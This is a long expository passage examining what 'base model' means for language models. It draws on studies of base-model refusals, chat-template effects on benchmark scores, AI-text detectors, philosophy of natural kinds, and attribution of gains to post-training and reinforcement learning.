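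Hewitt and colleagues also fine-tuned models on narrow tasks such as writing poetry, and the resulting models still answered a request for a recipe with a recipe. They also got a base model to follow instructions without training it, by multiplying its next-token probabilities by those of a hand-written model with three rules. The rules made the text more likely to end as it grew longer, discouraged repetition, and shifted the probabilities of 15 words. None of these methods fully matched ordinary instruction tuning, but if a change this small can produce answers, we can infer little about what a base model is able to do from how it responds by default.

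### Refusals from base models

Base models can refuse harmful requests, a behaviour people used to think only post-training could teach. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) compared three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and the original LLaMA 7B) with their chat versions, using Vicuna for LLaMA. They gave every model 100 harmful instructions from a public benchmark and counted outputs that began with phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

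By these averages, a single refusal is weak evidence that a model has been post-trained, because chat models refuse only about 1.9 times as often as base models (90% versus 48%). Compliance is stronger evidence that a model is a base model, because base models comply 5.2 times as often as chat models (52% versus 10%).

Prompt format complicates the comparison. Qwen's base model worked with the chat version's template. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense in the official template, so Kissane and colleagues changed the second speaker's name from "model" to "assistant" and added colons. For LLaMA, they used plain "USER" and "ASSISTANT" labels and left out Vicuna's system prompt, which might have influenced the base model's responses.

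LLaMA matters most here because Meta collected its web data before ChatGPT's release, so it is very unlikely to have learned to refuse from ChatGPT transcripts. It still refused about half the harmful requests, but in short, blunt sentences, while Vicuna gave long moral explanations. Removing a single direction from the activations nearly eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models, but not in LLaMA. Kissane and colleagues suggest that the newer models may have learned their style of refusal from ChatGPT text. They add that LLaMA's answers were often poor overall, which could also explain the difference.

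In the comments under the post, one reader doubted that the newer models were base models. Others cited the developers' reports that Qwen2's pretraining data included instruction data, as Qwen 1.5's might have, and that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's. One commenter replied that a model trained on filtered text, or on instruction data near the end, had still learned to predict the next word on the internet, and that it mattered little whether a sample came early or late. Someone answered that nobody disputed the next-token loss, only the phrase "on the internet", because synthetic data and private instruction examples don't come from there. The two sides largely agreed on how developers had trained the models but disagreed about whether "base model" refers to the training objective or to the source of the data.

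Filtering pretraining data could make a base model refuse more often by raising the share of refusals in the data, even if none are added. Suppose ten web documents each contain a harmful request, which someone refuses in three of them and complies with in the other seven. If a filter removes six of those seven, the share of refusals rises from 30% to 75%. The commenter who proposed filtering as the main cause withdrew that explanation because LLaMA also refused, but still thought filtering might help explain why newer base models refuse more eloquently.

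Others in the thread found refusals unsurprising in any text predictor. In ordinary writing, an assistant asked to do something terrible often refuses, while a villain's henchman does not. On this view, the word "Assistant" in the prompt explains much of the refusal behaviour. Changing it to "Henchman" could test this.

Changing only the prompt greatly changed how often Pythia 12B refused harmful requests. Pythia is a family of models that the non-profit EleutherAI trained on a public corpus called the Pile. With only the labels "User" and "Assistant", the 12B model refused 13% of the requests. With Vicuna's system prompt, which describes a curious user and a helpful, polite assistant, it refused all of them. Many of these were what Kissane and colleagues call incompetent refusals, in which the model says that it doesn't understand or can't do the task. The comment reporting this test gives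 no refusal rate for harmless requests under the same prompt, so the 100% rate doesn't show that the model recognised harm.

Newer base models also refuse harmful requests, but at very different rates. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that when 200 harmful requests were put directly to each base model, Qwen refused 97.5%, LLaMA 47.5% and Ministral 29.5%. Post-training raised all three rates, but Qwen's base model had complied with only five requests, so refusals barely distinguish it from its chat version.

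The paper suggests that developers may have filtered the pretraining data or added safety examples to it. Either could explain the rates, but so could a prompt format that suits one model family better than another. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) provides more direct evidence that pretraining can instil safe behaviour. The researchers trained their own base models, some with passages of safety reflection in the pretraining text. Before any fine-tuning, jailbreak prompts succeeded 9.89% of the time against the ordinary base model, and 2.92% and 1.01% of the time against the two versions trained with reflections.

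### When a change of format looks like a loss of ability

While developing Olmo 3 Base, Ai2 ran a trial in which a format change lowered the score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, from nearly 50 to zero. The team briefly trained copies of an unfinished model on the Tülu 3 dialogues, with the turns marked differently across copies. The tests also included CruxEval, in which a model predicts the input or output of a short program.

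| Marking of turns in the training dialogues | GSM8K | CruxEval |
|---|---|---|
| No chat template | 49.43 | 32.89 |
| Chat template in ordinary text | 46.02 | 29.65 |
| Chat template with special tokens | 0 | 18.91 |

Each special token is a separate entry in the model's vocabulary, with its own vector of weights. The tokens were absent from pretraining and first appeared in these dialogues. The model then kept producing them during the tests, and Ai2 attributes the lower scores mainly to the scoring program failing to find the answers in the output. The same template written in ordinary text lowered scores only slightly, so the dialogue layout was not the main problem.

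To see how this works, let c be the share of problems for which the output contains the right answer, and v the share of those right answers that the program manages to extract. The score is then

S = c · v

If stray tokens prevent the program from extracting any answer, the score is 0, even for a model that solves every problem. The CruxEval score fell to 57% of its earlier value. If the model's ability was unchanged, the program must have extracted only 57% as many right answers as before. The score alone can't show whether the model solved fewer problems or the program extracted a smaller share of its right answers. To find out, someone would have to remove the stray tokens and score the outputs again, or read the outputs by hand.

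The same problem affects tests of whether a model answers at all. Testing Gemma 2's base model only in the official chat template would suggest that it could not respond to a request, but renaming one speaker and adding some punctuation was enough to get answers. A low answering rate may therefore show only that the model doesn't recognise the format, and a high one may show that it has seen a lot of text in that format.

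The final mid-training mix for Olmo 3 Base has no chat template, so the model is familiar with requests followed by a blank line but not with chat prompts that use special tokens. Someone who tests it with special tokens could easily underestimate how much the instruction data changed it.

### Recognising post-training from style

A behavioural test can also look at how a model writes, whether or not it answers the prompt. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 texts from each of several models and trained a classifier to identify which model had written each one. The classifier could tell the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from the instruction-tuned version with 96.8% accuracy on new texts, compared with 50% for guessing.

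That figure may exaggerate the difference in style. Sun and colleagues normally had tuned models answer dialogue prompts and base models continue web text. If they did so here, the classifier could have succeeded by separating chat answers from web pages. The tuned models also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, while the base models sampled at random with a penalty for repetition. The difference in decoding probably mattered less than the prompts. Accuracy never exceeded 59.6% when the researchers tried to distinguish texts that one tuned model had produced with different decoding methods, though that test did not include a repetition penalty.

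Comparing base models only with each other avoids the problem, since they all received the same kind of prompt. When the classifier had to identify which of four families a text came from, its accuracy was 96.3% for tuned models and 87.3% for base models. For Llama and Qwen alone, the figures were 97.8% and 81.7%. Base models from different developers therefore write more alike than their tuned versions do, which makes sense if they imitate much the same web text. The tuned models had recognisable habits, such as Gemma's frequent use of "let me" and "know if". The first token of a tuned model's response was enough for about 50% accuracy. The base models mostly began with the same few words, such as "the" and "and".

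Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, controlled the prompts better by giving the base and tuned versions of Llama-3-8B the same opening sentences, taken from 256 human-written passages. They then ran the continuations through two commercial detectors of AI-written text. On average, GPTZero put the probability of human authorship at 96.7% for the base model's text and 30.3% for the tuned model's, while Pangram put it at 98.8% and 17.1%. The gap was similar for Qwen3-8B, and when the openings came from AI-written passages. These detectors apparently respond more to traits that post-training introduces than to machine authorship itself.

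Further training can remove much of that evidence. When Xu and colleagues trained the tuned models on educational web pages with the ordinary pretraining loss, the detectors again rated the models' text as much more human. So a checkpoint that writes like a base model may already have been through full post-training.

An independent detector, tested on older models, was also worse at identifying text from base models than from tuned ones. *SPADE* (2026) reports how often its detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, where guessing would give 50%. The average over three model families was 94.4% for tuned models and 77.6% for base models.

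But detectors can improve, so whether a model "writes like a base model" by this measure depends partly on how recent the detector is. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (2026) tested a newer version of Pangram on 30 continuations from each model. Pangram flagged 10 of Llama-3-8B's texts as wholly or partly AI-written, 14 of Qwen3-8B's and 8 of OLMo-2-7B's. With so few texts, the differences among these three models could easily be due to chance. It flagged only three and one from the two largest base models tested, which have 27 and 32 billion parameters respectively.

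### Errors in both directions, and a fair test

A behavioural test for post-training gives a false positive when a model that has had none answers like an assistant. The Qwen model that refused 195 of 200 harmful requests is an example, assuming its developer is right to label it a base model. Such errors become more common as developers add instruction data and safety examples to pretraining. Pythia with Vicuna's system prompt is also a false positive, but it results from the prompt rather than the training data and can happen with any capable text predictor.

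A false negative is a post-trained model that doesn't answer. The prompt format may be wrong, or the post-training may have had a narrower purpose. For example, a model fine-tuned only to complete code may ignore a question about vinegar. Xu and colleagues retrained tuned models on web pages. Those models are false negatives for a test based on detectors, but they might still answer a request in their usual chat template.

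A base model can both answer questions and continue documents. In *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, Freeburg (2026) gave base models passages of nearly 8,000 tokens from books, with the chapter headings deleted, to see whether they would put headings back. With random sampling, Qwen3 1.7B added none in 31 continuations, and the 0.6B model's only apparent heading was a numbered endnote. Qwen's developers were already adding instruction data to pretraining before Qwen3, yet its base models could continue a book without using the layout of a chatbot's answer. Testing with questions alone would miss this, so tests should also include openings of documents.

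The choice of decoding method can outweigh other factors. When Freeburg used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, 1,251 of 1,328 continuations from four base models fell into repetitive loops. With sampling, none of the 153 from either of the two models tested did. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found a similar effect when it compared models' writing with human texts. GPT-3.5 Turbo in completion mode did very well at a temperature of 1, sampling from its full distribution, but came second to last at a temperature of 0, which amounts to greedy decoding. Kissane and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so their refusal rates don't measure how often each model would refuse if sampled.

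A fair comparison would use the same requests, system prompt, decoding settings, length limit and judge for both models. It should also compare each base model with its own post-trained version, because a small or weak model may fail to answer for lack of ability rather than lack of post-training. The prompt format is harder to hold fixed, because a chat template is normal for the post-trained model but may be unfamiliar to the base model, while plain text may put the post-trained model at a disadvantage.

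It is best to run both models in both plain text and a chat template, and to report all four rates. Suppose a base model answers 20% of requests in plain text and 85% in a chat template, while its tuned version answers 90% and 98%. Post-training then appears to add 70 percentage points in plain text and 13 in the template. Both figures are correct, but averaging them would hide the main finding, which is that the base model could already answer most requests and needed only the template to do so.

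The judge that labels outputs as refusals needs the same care. One that matches a list of opening phrases counts "I'm sorry" as a refusal even when the output is an apology for not understanding the request, and it misses refusals in unusual words. Kissane and colleagues checked some of the outputs by hand. They also warn against relying heavily on the exact rates for base models, because small edits to a prompt can change them considerably. For Pythia 12B, a useful report would give both refusal rates, 13% and 100%, with the prompt that produced each.

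## Natural kind, spectrum or several properties under one name

The four criteria can classify the same checkpoint differently. Baguettotron is a base model by training phase and a post-trained model by behaviour, and the FineInstructions models can be classified as either, depending on a loss mask. Perhaps one criterion is right and the others approximate it, or perhaps "base model" no longer names a single kind of thing. Philosophers of science have debated the same choice for chemical elements and biological species, and have proposed more than two answers.

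### What makes a kind natural

A natural kind is a group that reflects how the world itself is divided, rather than the interests of whoever does the sorting. Zinc is a natural kind, but culinary vegetables are not, because cooks decide what belongs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) lists six criteria that philosophers have proposed for natural kinds, several of them disputed. The two that matter most here are that studying some members of a kind should let us draw conclusions about others, and that there should be no smooth transition from one kind to the next. Something man-made can still belong to a natural kind, as synthetic vitamin C does. Whether a kind can be natural when all its members are artificial, as language models are, is open to debate.

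Philosophers also disagree about what makes a group of things a kind. Essentialists look for a property that all members and only members have, such as the 79 protons in the nucleus of a gold atom, and expect it to explain the other properties they share. Biological species seldom have one. Richard Boyd therefore proposed that some kinds are homeostatic property clusters, groups of properties that often occur together because of some underlying mechanism. Members of a camouflaged species tend to share a colour because predators catch the ones that stand out, but an oddly coloured animal can still belong to the species.

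Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, keeps Boyd's view that kinds are clusters of properties but drops the requirement that a causal mechanism hold the properties together. The properties of elementary particles always occur together, and no causal process seems to be needed to keep them together. On Slater's account, the properties only have to occur together stably enough for people to infer some of them from others. John Dupré moves further from essentialism with his "promiscuous realism", which holds that the world has many real divisions that cut across one another, and that the right one depends on the question. Florists can count the calla lily as a lily while botanists don't, without either being mistaken.

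All of these accounts connect kinds with inference, which suggests a working test for "base model" based on whether knowing the label lets someone reliably infer further properties. Jade fails a test like this because the name covers two different minerals, so a measurement on one piece may not hold for the next. White objects also fail, because little else follows from their being white.

A label passes the test for a property only if nearly all models with that label have the property. The property must also be much more common among those models than among language models in general, or the label adds no information. Compliance with harmful requests fails the first condition. The base models that Kissane and colleagues tested complied far more often than the chat models, but predicting compliance from the label would still have been wrong almost half the time.

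### Seven cases

The table sets seven models against the four criteria.

| Model | Objective | Provenance | Phase | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 | Next-token prediction on every token | Almost entirely human, from before ChatGPT | End of pretraining | Continues text, but refused about half of harmful requests in a chat layout |
| Qwen2 base | Next-token prediction; any masking unknown | Includes instruction data and model-written text; amounts unknown | End of pretraining | Unknown |
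| Olmo 3 Base (7B) | Next-token prediction on every token | About 1% synthetic, a quarter of it instruction data and thinking traces | After mid-training and context extension | Unknown |
| Trinity TrueBase | Next-token prediction; any masking unknown | Probably at least 8% synthetic; no chat data, according to Arcee | Before the learning rate falls | Unknown |
| FineInstructions | Next-token prediction on instructions and answers; masking unknown | Pairs built by models, with answers copied mostly from human text | End of the only phase | Answers |
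| Baguettotron | Next-token prediction; any masking unknown | Entirely synthetic, based on encyclopaedia articles | End of the only phase | Answers, and declines some questions |
| Model pretrained partly with RL | Next-token prediction, then a reward | Human web text | Pretraining, by name | Unknown |

The TrueBase figure is based on an estimate that at least 1 trillion of the 13 trillion tokens in the first phase of the data mix were synthetic.

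The last row describes a design rather than a released model. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) turns next-token prediction into a reasoning task by rewarding a model for reasoning its way to the correct token, and proposes scaling this up to web text. The row is for a hypothetical developer who trains only on human-written pages, first with the ordinary loss and then with the reward.

Related proposals combine rewards with other kinds of text. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), the model reasons about the next segment of an unlabelled text, and the real segment serves as the correct answer. The method in *RLP* (2025) works on web pages, academic papers and SFT datasets. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) uses a stronger, post-trained model to rewrite the pretraining text and judge the new model's continuations. We therefore can't infer who wrote the text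 from the fact that a developer used a reward.

### A kind defined by imitation

To treat base models as a natural kind with a sharp boundary, one could define a base model as one trained only to maximize the likelihood of text it did not produce. This puts the boundary at reinforcement learning. A model either has had a reward-based update or has not, just as no atom falls between chlorine, with 17 protons, and argon, with 18. A model can cross this boundary and still be the same network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a comparable change, in which a neptunium nucleus emits an electron and becomes plutonium while arguably remaining the same nucleus.

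The definition also has some support among developers. Singh (2026), head of pretraining at Arcee AI, says in the talk *The Base Model is Dead* that dividing training into pretraining, mid-training, post-training and RL "gets a bit muddy". He prefers two broad paradigms, supervised learning through next-token prediction and RL. The two differ in their effect on the model, since likelihood training, unlike a reward for correct answers, pushes a model to match the frequencies in its training text.

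In the table, the first six models fall on one side and the last on the other. Vicuna would also count as a base model, since it learned by likelihood from conversations that ChatGPT had written. The group would then include LLaMA 1, a question answerer trained on an encyclopaedia, and a chatbot. They all approximate the text they trained on, but a researcher has to know what that text was to predict anything more specific.

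Chan and colleagues argue that a wrong answer is poor evidence of bad reasoning in a base model but good evidence in an instruct model, because a successful response always follows the assistant marker in the instruct model's training. This contrast depends on the training text, and they expect pretraining data to contain no such markers.

FineInstructions does not fit that expectation. Patel and colleagues put "Instruction:" and "Answer:" into every training example and used a judge model to remove pairs with poor answers. For the resulting model, a good answer is a plausible continuation after "Answer:", so a wrong answer is evidence of failure. Chan and colleagues' inference therefore holds for LLaMA 1 but not for a FineInstructions model, although both learned only by maximizing likelihood. This makes imitation-trained models more like white objects, which need share only their color,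 than like a natural kind such as gold.

Requiring that the model did not produce its training text causes a separate problem. Two networks could start with identical weights. The first writes a thousand solutions, a program keeps the correct ones, and both networks train on them in the same order with the same loss. Their weights stay identical, but only the second has learned solely from text it did not produce, so the definition puts them in different categories even though they behave identically on every prompt. Dropping the requirement avoids this, but then a model could be trained repeatedly on its own graded answers, which comes close to reinforcement learning, and still count as a base model.

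### A cluster held together by cost and custom

Boyd's account fits the history better. Good answers to instructions used to be expensive because developers had to pay people to write them, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Nobody could fill a corpus of trillions of tokens that way. Developers therefore pretrained models on text that people had written for other reasons, computing the loss on all of it, and saved these answers for the end of training. Before that last stage, a model had seen few requests followed by good replies and didn't reliably give good replies itself. Other laboratories reinforced the pattern by copying the recipe and releasing base and post-trained models in pairs.

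The properties stopped occurring together once answers became cheap to produce, as expected if cost had linked them. Patel and colleagues generated more than a billion instruction-answer pairs with a model of only 3 billion parameters. It wrote only the first and last few words of each quoted passage, and a program copied the rest from the document, so the model did not have to write out most of the answers. Scarcity was still part of the reason such data was left out of the first stage of Olmo 3's training, but the base model was trained on it later.

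Developers also now have reasons to mix the stages. Singh explains that reinforcement learning used to be a "cherry on top" but now accounts for large gains in reasoning and software work. Pretraining has therefore become preparation for it. By his count, web text and Wikipedia made up about 85% of GPT-3's training mix, and general knowledge made up about half of Llama 3's. Web text fell to 15% of the mix for Microsoft AI's MAI-Base-1.

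He adds a technical reason that applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. Training has to keep the number of tokens each expert processes about equal. If post-training data looks very different from everything before it, some experts process far more tokens than others. According to Singh, Microsoft AI had to sharply increase the strength of its balancing term during SFT for this reason. Including some post-training data earlier lets the model settle into a stable division of tokens from the start.

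Whether cost and custom count as a homeostatic mechanism is debatable. Both consist of human decisions that were partly responses to the category itself, as when a laboratory released a base model because others did. Critics of Boyd have argued that even in biology, people decide partly by convention where one mechanism ends and another begins. Slater's version avoids the dispute because it requires only that the properties occur together reliably enough to support inference, whatever the cause. For a few years they did, and now they occur together less reliably.

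A sceptic could reply that the original cluster was never well tested. InstructGPT and Vicuna came from much the same recipe, so they are hardly independent evidence that the four marks belong together. The table isn't a representative sample of current models either. It includes unusual cases because they meet some of the criteria but not others, so it can show that the properties can occur separately but not how often they do. Most models labelled "base" are probably more like Olmo 3 Base than like Baguettotron.

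### Why a single scale breaks down

A loosened cluster can look like a spectrum, with LLaMA 1 at one end, a finished assistant at the other and current base models somewhere between. Much of the evidence fits this view, since instruction data can make up any share of a corpus, answering rates can take any value from 0 to 1, and a loss mask can give prompt tokens a weight of 0.1. A spectrum would also explain why people argue about Qwen's models and not about LLaMA 1. John Locke reasoned similarly about species. He expected gaps between real species, and since he saw only gradual differences, he concluded that people had drawn the boundaries.

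A spectrum needs a single ordering, however, and the criteria have to agree on it. Let o(m) measure how base-like a model m is by training objective and p(m) how base-like it is by provenance. A common scale s has to respect both:

if o(a) > o(b), then s(a) > s(b)

if p(a) > p(b), then s(a) > s(b)

Baguettotron never trained on a reward, so by training objective it is closer to a base model than the model pretrained partly with RL. But that model learned from human web text and Baguettotron from synthetic text, so the order reverses when they are ranked by data source. A single scale that followed both criteria would have to rank each model above the other, which is impossible.

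Averaging the two scores doesn't remove the conflict, because somebody has to choose the weights. Suppose provenance is the share of human text, which gives R a score of 1 and Baguettotron 0. Suppose objective is the share of updates that used the ordinary loss, and R made 90% of its updates that way, for a score of 0.9 against Baguettotron's 1. If w is the weight on objective, then

s(B) = w

s(R) = 0.9w + (1 − w) = 1 − 0.1w

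Baguettotron ranks as the more base-like model only if the weight w is above 0.91. If a single reward-based update is enough to reduce the objective score to 0, the threshold falls to 0.5. The ranking depends on the weight and the unit of measurement, and nothing about the two models determines either.

A rough spectrum of base models could still be useful if the criteria were strongly correlated, even if they ranked some pairs in opposite orders. "Size" is a useful word for people because taller people are usually heavier, though not always. The criteria in the table are not strongly correlated. Objective and provenance both give a strict ranking for five pairs, each consisting of R and one of the five models trained partly or wholly on synthetic text, and they rank all five in opposite orders. This is weak evidence, because R is an invented model and appears in every pair. A proper test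 would measure the correlation across a large, representative set of released models, which would be difficult while so many developers withhold the details of their data.

A partial order is more cautious. It ranks one model above another only if the first is at least as base-like by every criterion and more so by at least one. If the only criteria are objective and provenance, LLaMA 1 ranks above both Olmo 3 Base and R, and Olmo 3 Base ranks above Baguettotron. But R can't be ranked against Olmo 3 Base or Baguettotron.

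A profile of scores preserves more information. Scored on objective and provenance, Baguettotron would be (1, 0) and R would be (0.9, 1), which shows that they are close in objective and as far apart as possible in provenance. The criteria can also be divided into parts with their own scores. Olmo 3 Base is more base-like than TrueBase by share of synthetic text, with about 1% against probably 8% or more. The ranking is probably reversed by share of chat data and thinking traces. The spectrum view is right about each of these quantities taken separately.

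### Base relative to what comes next

The relational sense of "base", a checkpoint that a later training stage starts from, could also be the only one worth keeping. A relational property can still be real. For example, whether an animal belongs to a species may depend on its ancestry rather than on anything inside it.

This sense of "base model" supports good inferences about pairs of models. *It's All Training* calls Baguettotron "the base model" when describing its further adaptation. To teach it to call software tools, the developers kept the same next-token objective and continued training for about 1.5 billion tokens on a mix of 70% tool-calling examples and 30% general SYNTH data. The original model had produced no tool calls. After the added training, the 600-million-parameter version scored 53.1% on a standard test of tool calling. The paper concludes that the ability came from the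 new data, which holds even though the base model had learned from instructions since its first update.

Singh uses "base" in a related but more demanding sense. He asks what would make the best prior for reinforcement learning (RL), meaning the stock of behaviours that a model can already produce and that rewards can then strengthen. He cites research that found a model needs some exposure to basic skills before RL, and can then learn to combine them during it. By this standard, instruction-like data can improve a base model, even though it makes the model less of a base model by the criterion of provenance. Nvidia seems to agree that such data can help, since three of the categories in the published pretraining mix for its Nemotron 3 Ultra have the prefix "SFT".

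The drawback of the relational sense is that it excludes no model. All seven models can qualify, and so can any finished chatbot. If we know only that one checkpoint is the base of another, we can infer that the two share much of their knowledge and usually an architecture, but not how the base checkpoint responds to a request.

### Doing without the word

If nearly everything can be a base model, the term may not be worth keeping. The title *It's All Training* expresses this view, and the tool-calling experiment supports it. The developers note that the new data has the same format and objective as SYNTH, so they could have mixed it into the original training run. Nobody would then call the result a base model plus post-training. The two approaches differ in when the model trains on the new data, which might affect the outcome but doesn't change the type of learning.

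W. V. Quine expected developed sciences to replace their general ideas of similarity and kind with more specific ones. Zoologists, for example, can ask how recently two animals' last common ancestor lived instead of how similar the animals are. In the same way, a researcher could report that a quarter of a percent of Olmo 3 Base's training tokens were instruction data or thinking traces, and that no update used a reward, instead of asking whether it is a real base model.

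Replacing the label "base" with a description of the training data works well for Olmo 3, because Ai2 published the data. For Qwen2, the description would be a list of unknowns, and "base" is more informative because it at least places the checkpoint before Alibaba's SFT and preference tuning. People who argue against the old distinction also keep parts of it. The developers of Baguettotron still write "base model", and Singh follows the title of his talk with "but not really".

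Pluralism is a less drastic option. Dupré (1996), in *Promiscuous Realism*, argues that evolution is a diverse set of processes, so there is no reason to expect it to produce one privileged set of categories. Language model training is at least as diverse. A historian of web text and an engineer choosing a starting point for RL could both use "base model" correctly to mean different groups of models.

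Dupré also considers a compromise in which each field keeps a single classification scheme. He objects that ecologists would need all the schemes together, because they study organisms that different fields classify. A public leaderboard has the same problem, because it ranks models from laboratories that end pretraining at different points. Its maintainers can avoid some of the confusion by stating which criterion they use for the "base" category.

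In *Promiscuous Realism*, Wilson argued against Dupré that biologists could still combine their different notions of species into one. Dupré thought this unlikely but conceded that he could not rule it out. Developers could likewise converge on one recipe. If they did, "base model" would again name a stable cluster, though a different one from that of 2022.

### What the label still predicts

Some inferences from "base" remain fairly safe. The checkpoint, almost by definition, comes from before its developer's main SFT and preference tuning. It will usually be less assistant-like than its own post-trained version, even where both answer questions. The Qwen base model that refused nearly every harmful request still refused more after post-training. Detectors also tend to score a base model's continuations as more human-like than its post-trained version's, as Xu and colleagues found even for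 Qwen3-8B.

For now, a model called "base" has also probably not been trained directly on rewards. This inference would fail if methods such as reinforcement pre-training became common and developers still called the resulting models "base".

The label "base model" no longer implies that people wrote the training text, or that the model saw no demonstrations of how to respond to a request. When both were true, researchers could conclude that an ability found in a base model came from predicting ordinary text. But a current base model that refuses a request or checks its own work may have seen examples of that behavior in training.

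Base models can answer questions even when they are trained on ordinary documents. In a comparison on 300 billion tokens, Patel and colleagues gave their 1.8-billion-parameter control, trained on such documents, the same "Instruction:" and "Answer:" layout as the FineInstructions model. They inspected the outputs by hand and found that all their models could respond reasonably well. In direct comparisons, a judge preferred the FineInstructions model's answer 63.6% of the time, and the control won more than a third.

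Knowing a model's release date restores much of the information that the label "base" has lost. For a model from early 2023, the label still supports most of the old inferences, because few other approaches to pretraining were practical then. For a model from 2026, it suggests that the training data included a large amount of code and some deliberate preparation for reasoning. It reveals little about how much of the text is synthetic, since Microsoft AI and Nvidia made opposite choices about that in the same year.

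## Studies of what post-training adds

Researchers often measure the effect of post-training by running the same test on a base model and its post-trained version, then crediting the difference in scores to post-training. This inference holds only if the base model has not already learned from the kind of data whose effect they want to measure, and a model labeled "base" may now have been trained on such data.

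### How the subtraction goes wrong

Suppose we want to know how much worked solutions teach a model to check its own answers. Developer A pretrains a network on web text and then fine-tunes it on worked solutions. Developer B uses the same network, web text and fine-tuning, but also puts a large batch of similar solutions into mid-training. We count the answers that include a check:

| | Base model | After fine-tuning | Difference |
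|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 10% | 70% | 60 points |
| Developer B | 55% | 72% | 17 points |

The two finished models check their answers about equally often, and both learned to do so from the same kind of text. But subtracting the base model's rate from the finished model's gives a post-training effect of 17 points for B's model and 60 for the other, because B's model learned most of this habit before the checkpoint that B calls "base".

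Write S(m, f) for the score, where m is 1 if mid-training included the solutions and f is 1 if fine-tuning did. A study of B's two checkpoints measures

S(1, 1) − S(1, 0) = 72 − 55 = 17

while the effect of fine-tuning on a model that had never seen such solutions is

S(0, 1) − S(0, 0) = 70 − 10 = 60

If B wants to know whether fine-tuning is worth doing, 17 is the right number. It is misleading to report it as the amount that worked solutions add to a model pretrained on ordinary text. Calculating that amount requires S(0, 0) and S(0, 1), and B may never have trained either model.

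The opposite error is to overestimate what post-training adds. If the test uses a question format that the base model handles badly, the base model scores below its actual ability. Subtracting its score from the post-trained model's score then counts an ability the base model already had as a gain from post-training. A single study can contain both errors.

### Reinforcement learning on base models

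DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning. During training, the model's answers grew longer and it began to pause and correct itself, which became known as its "aha moment". The design looks ideal for attribution because reinforcement learning was the only step between the two checkpoints. Most groups that tried to repeat the experiment started from Qwen2.5 base models.

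In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 questions from the MATH training set, with no added text and before any reinforcement learning. GPT-4o mini judged whether each output was an answer, right or wrong. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the question came in a template describing a conversation between a user and an assistant.

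Templates lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 competition problems, and the last column gives the average score across AIME 2024 and four other mathematics benchmarks.

| Prompt for the base model | AIME 2024 problems solved | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's template for R1-Zero | 0 | 0.0% |
| Four solved examples | 1 | 23.8% |
| Qwen's chat template | 5 | 26.5% |
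| The question alone | 6 | 38.2% |

(The paper prints the AIME score for the question alone as 0.2, but the average works out only if it is 20.0, or 6 problems.)

Liu and colleagues then trained this model by reinforcement learning, using Qwen's template and the harder MATH problems. After 27 hours on eight graphics processors, it solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems (43.3%). That is 13 more than the base model solved with DeepSeek's template, but 7 more than it solved when given the question alone. A difference of one or two problems could be luck, but the choice of baseline prompt nearly doubles the apparent effect of the same training run. Liu and colleagues also report that a badly matched template can destroy a model's reasoning at the start of training, which reinforcement learning must then rebuild.

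Liu and colleagues hypothesize that Alibaba pretrained the Qwen models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would explain the Qwen results. Qwen2.5-Math's developers do report using chat data in pretraining. Because the loss on a joined question and answer includes the SFT loss, Liu and colleagues call the models "SFT-like" even without a template. The hypothesis fits the scores, but only Alibaba could confirm how it formatted the data.

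DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate when given the question alone, so Liu and colleagues call it a nearly pure base model. With DeepSeek's template, however, it wrote things like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did this more often, but its self-corrections were not necessarily associated with higher accuracy. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have strengthened a behaviour the base model already had. The low answering rate doesn't settle where that behaviour came from, because a corpus could contain plenty of model-written reasoning without making a model answer bare questions by default.

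Some of the growth in answer length that looked like a model learning to think for longer came from a detail of the training algorithm. The usual algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question and compares each one's reward with the group average to get an "advantage". It then divides each response's contribution to the update by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets a penalty of 0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only 0.001 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long, so wrong answers tend to grow. When Liu and colleagues removed this division and a second normalisation, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer.

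### Gains from random rewards

According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that models such as Qwen2.5-Math became substantially more accurate when trained by reinforcement learning with random or even incorrect rewards. These gains would not be expected if reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason by rewarding correct answers. Other model families did not show comparable gains.

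*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) follows Shao and colleagues in defining three rewards that don't favor correct answers. The first gives 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. The second rewards only wrong answers. The third rewards answers that match the most common answer among the model's own responses, but only when that answer is wrong.

The coin toss is the most puzzling, because on average it should not move the model at all. The advantage A then has nothing to do with the response y, so the expected update is

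E[A · ∇log p(y | x)] = E[A] · E[∇log p(y | x)] = 0

Something other than information about correct answers must be producing the gains, and researchers have proposed two main candidates.

The first is contamination, meaning that the test questions and their answers were in the pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that Qwen2.5 had memorised benchmark problems and that even a meaningless reward could prompt it to recall them. When the researchers tested this on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have read, accurate rewards improved performance, but random and incorrect rewards did not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* argues that particular layers are responsible for a switch from reasoning to recall. However, it selects its test cases by treating a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which could also happen because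 the model's output had become more consistent.

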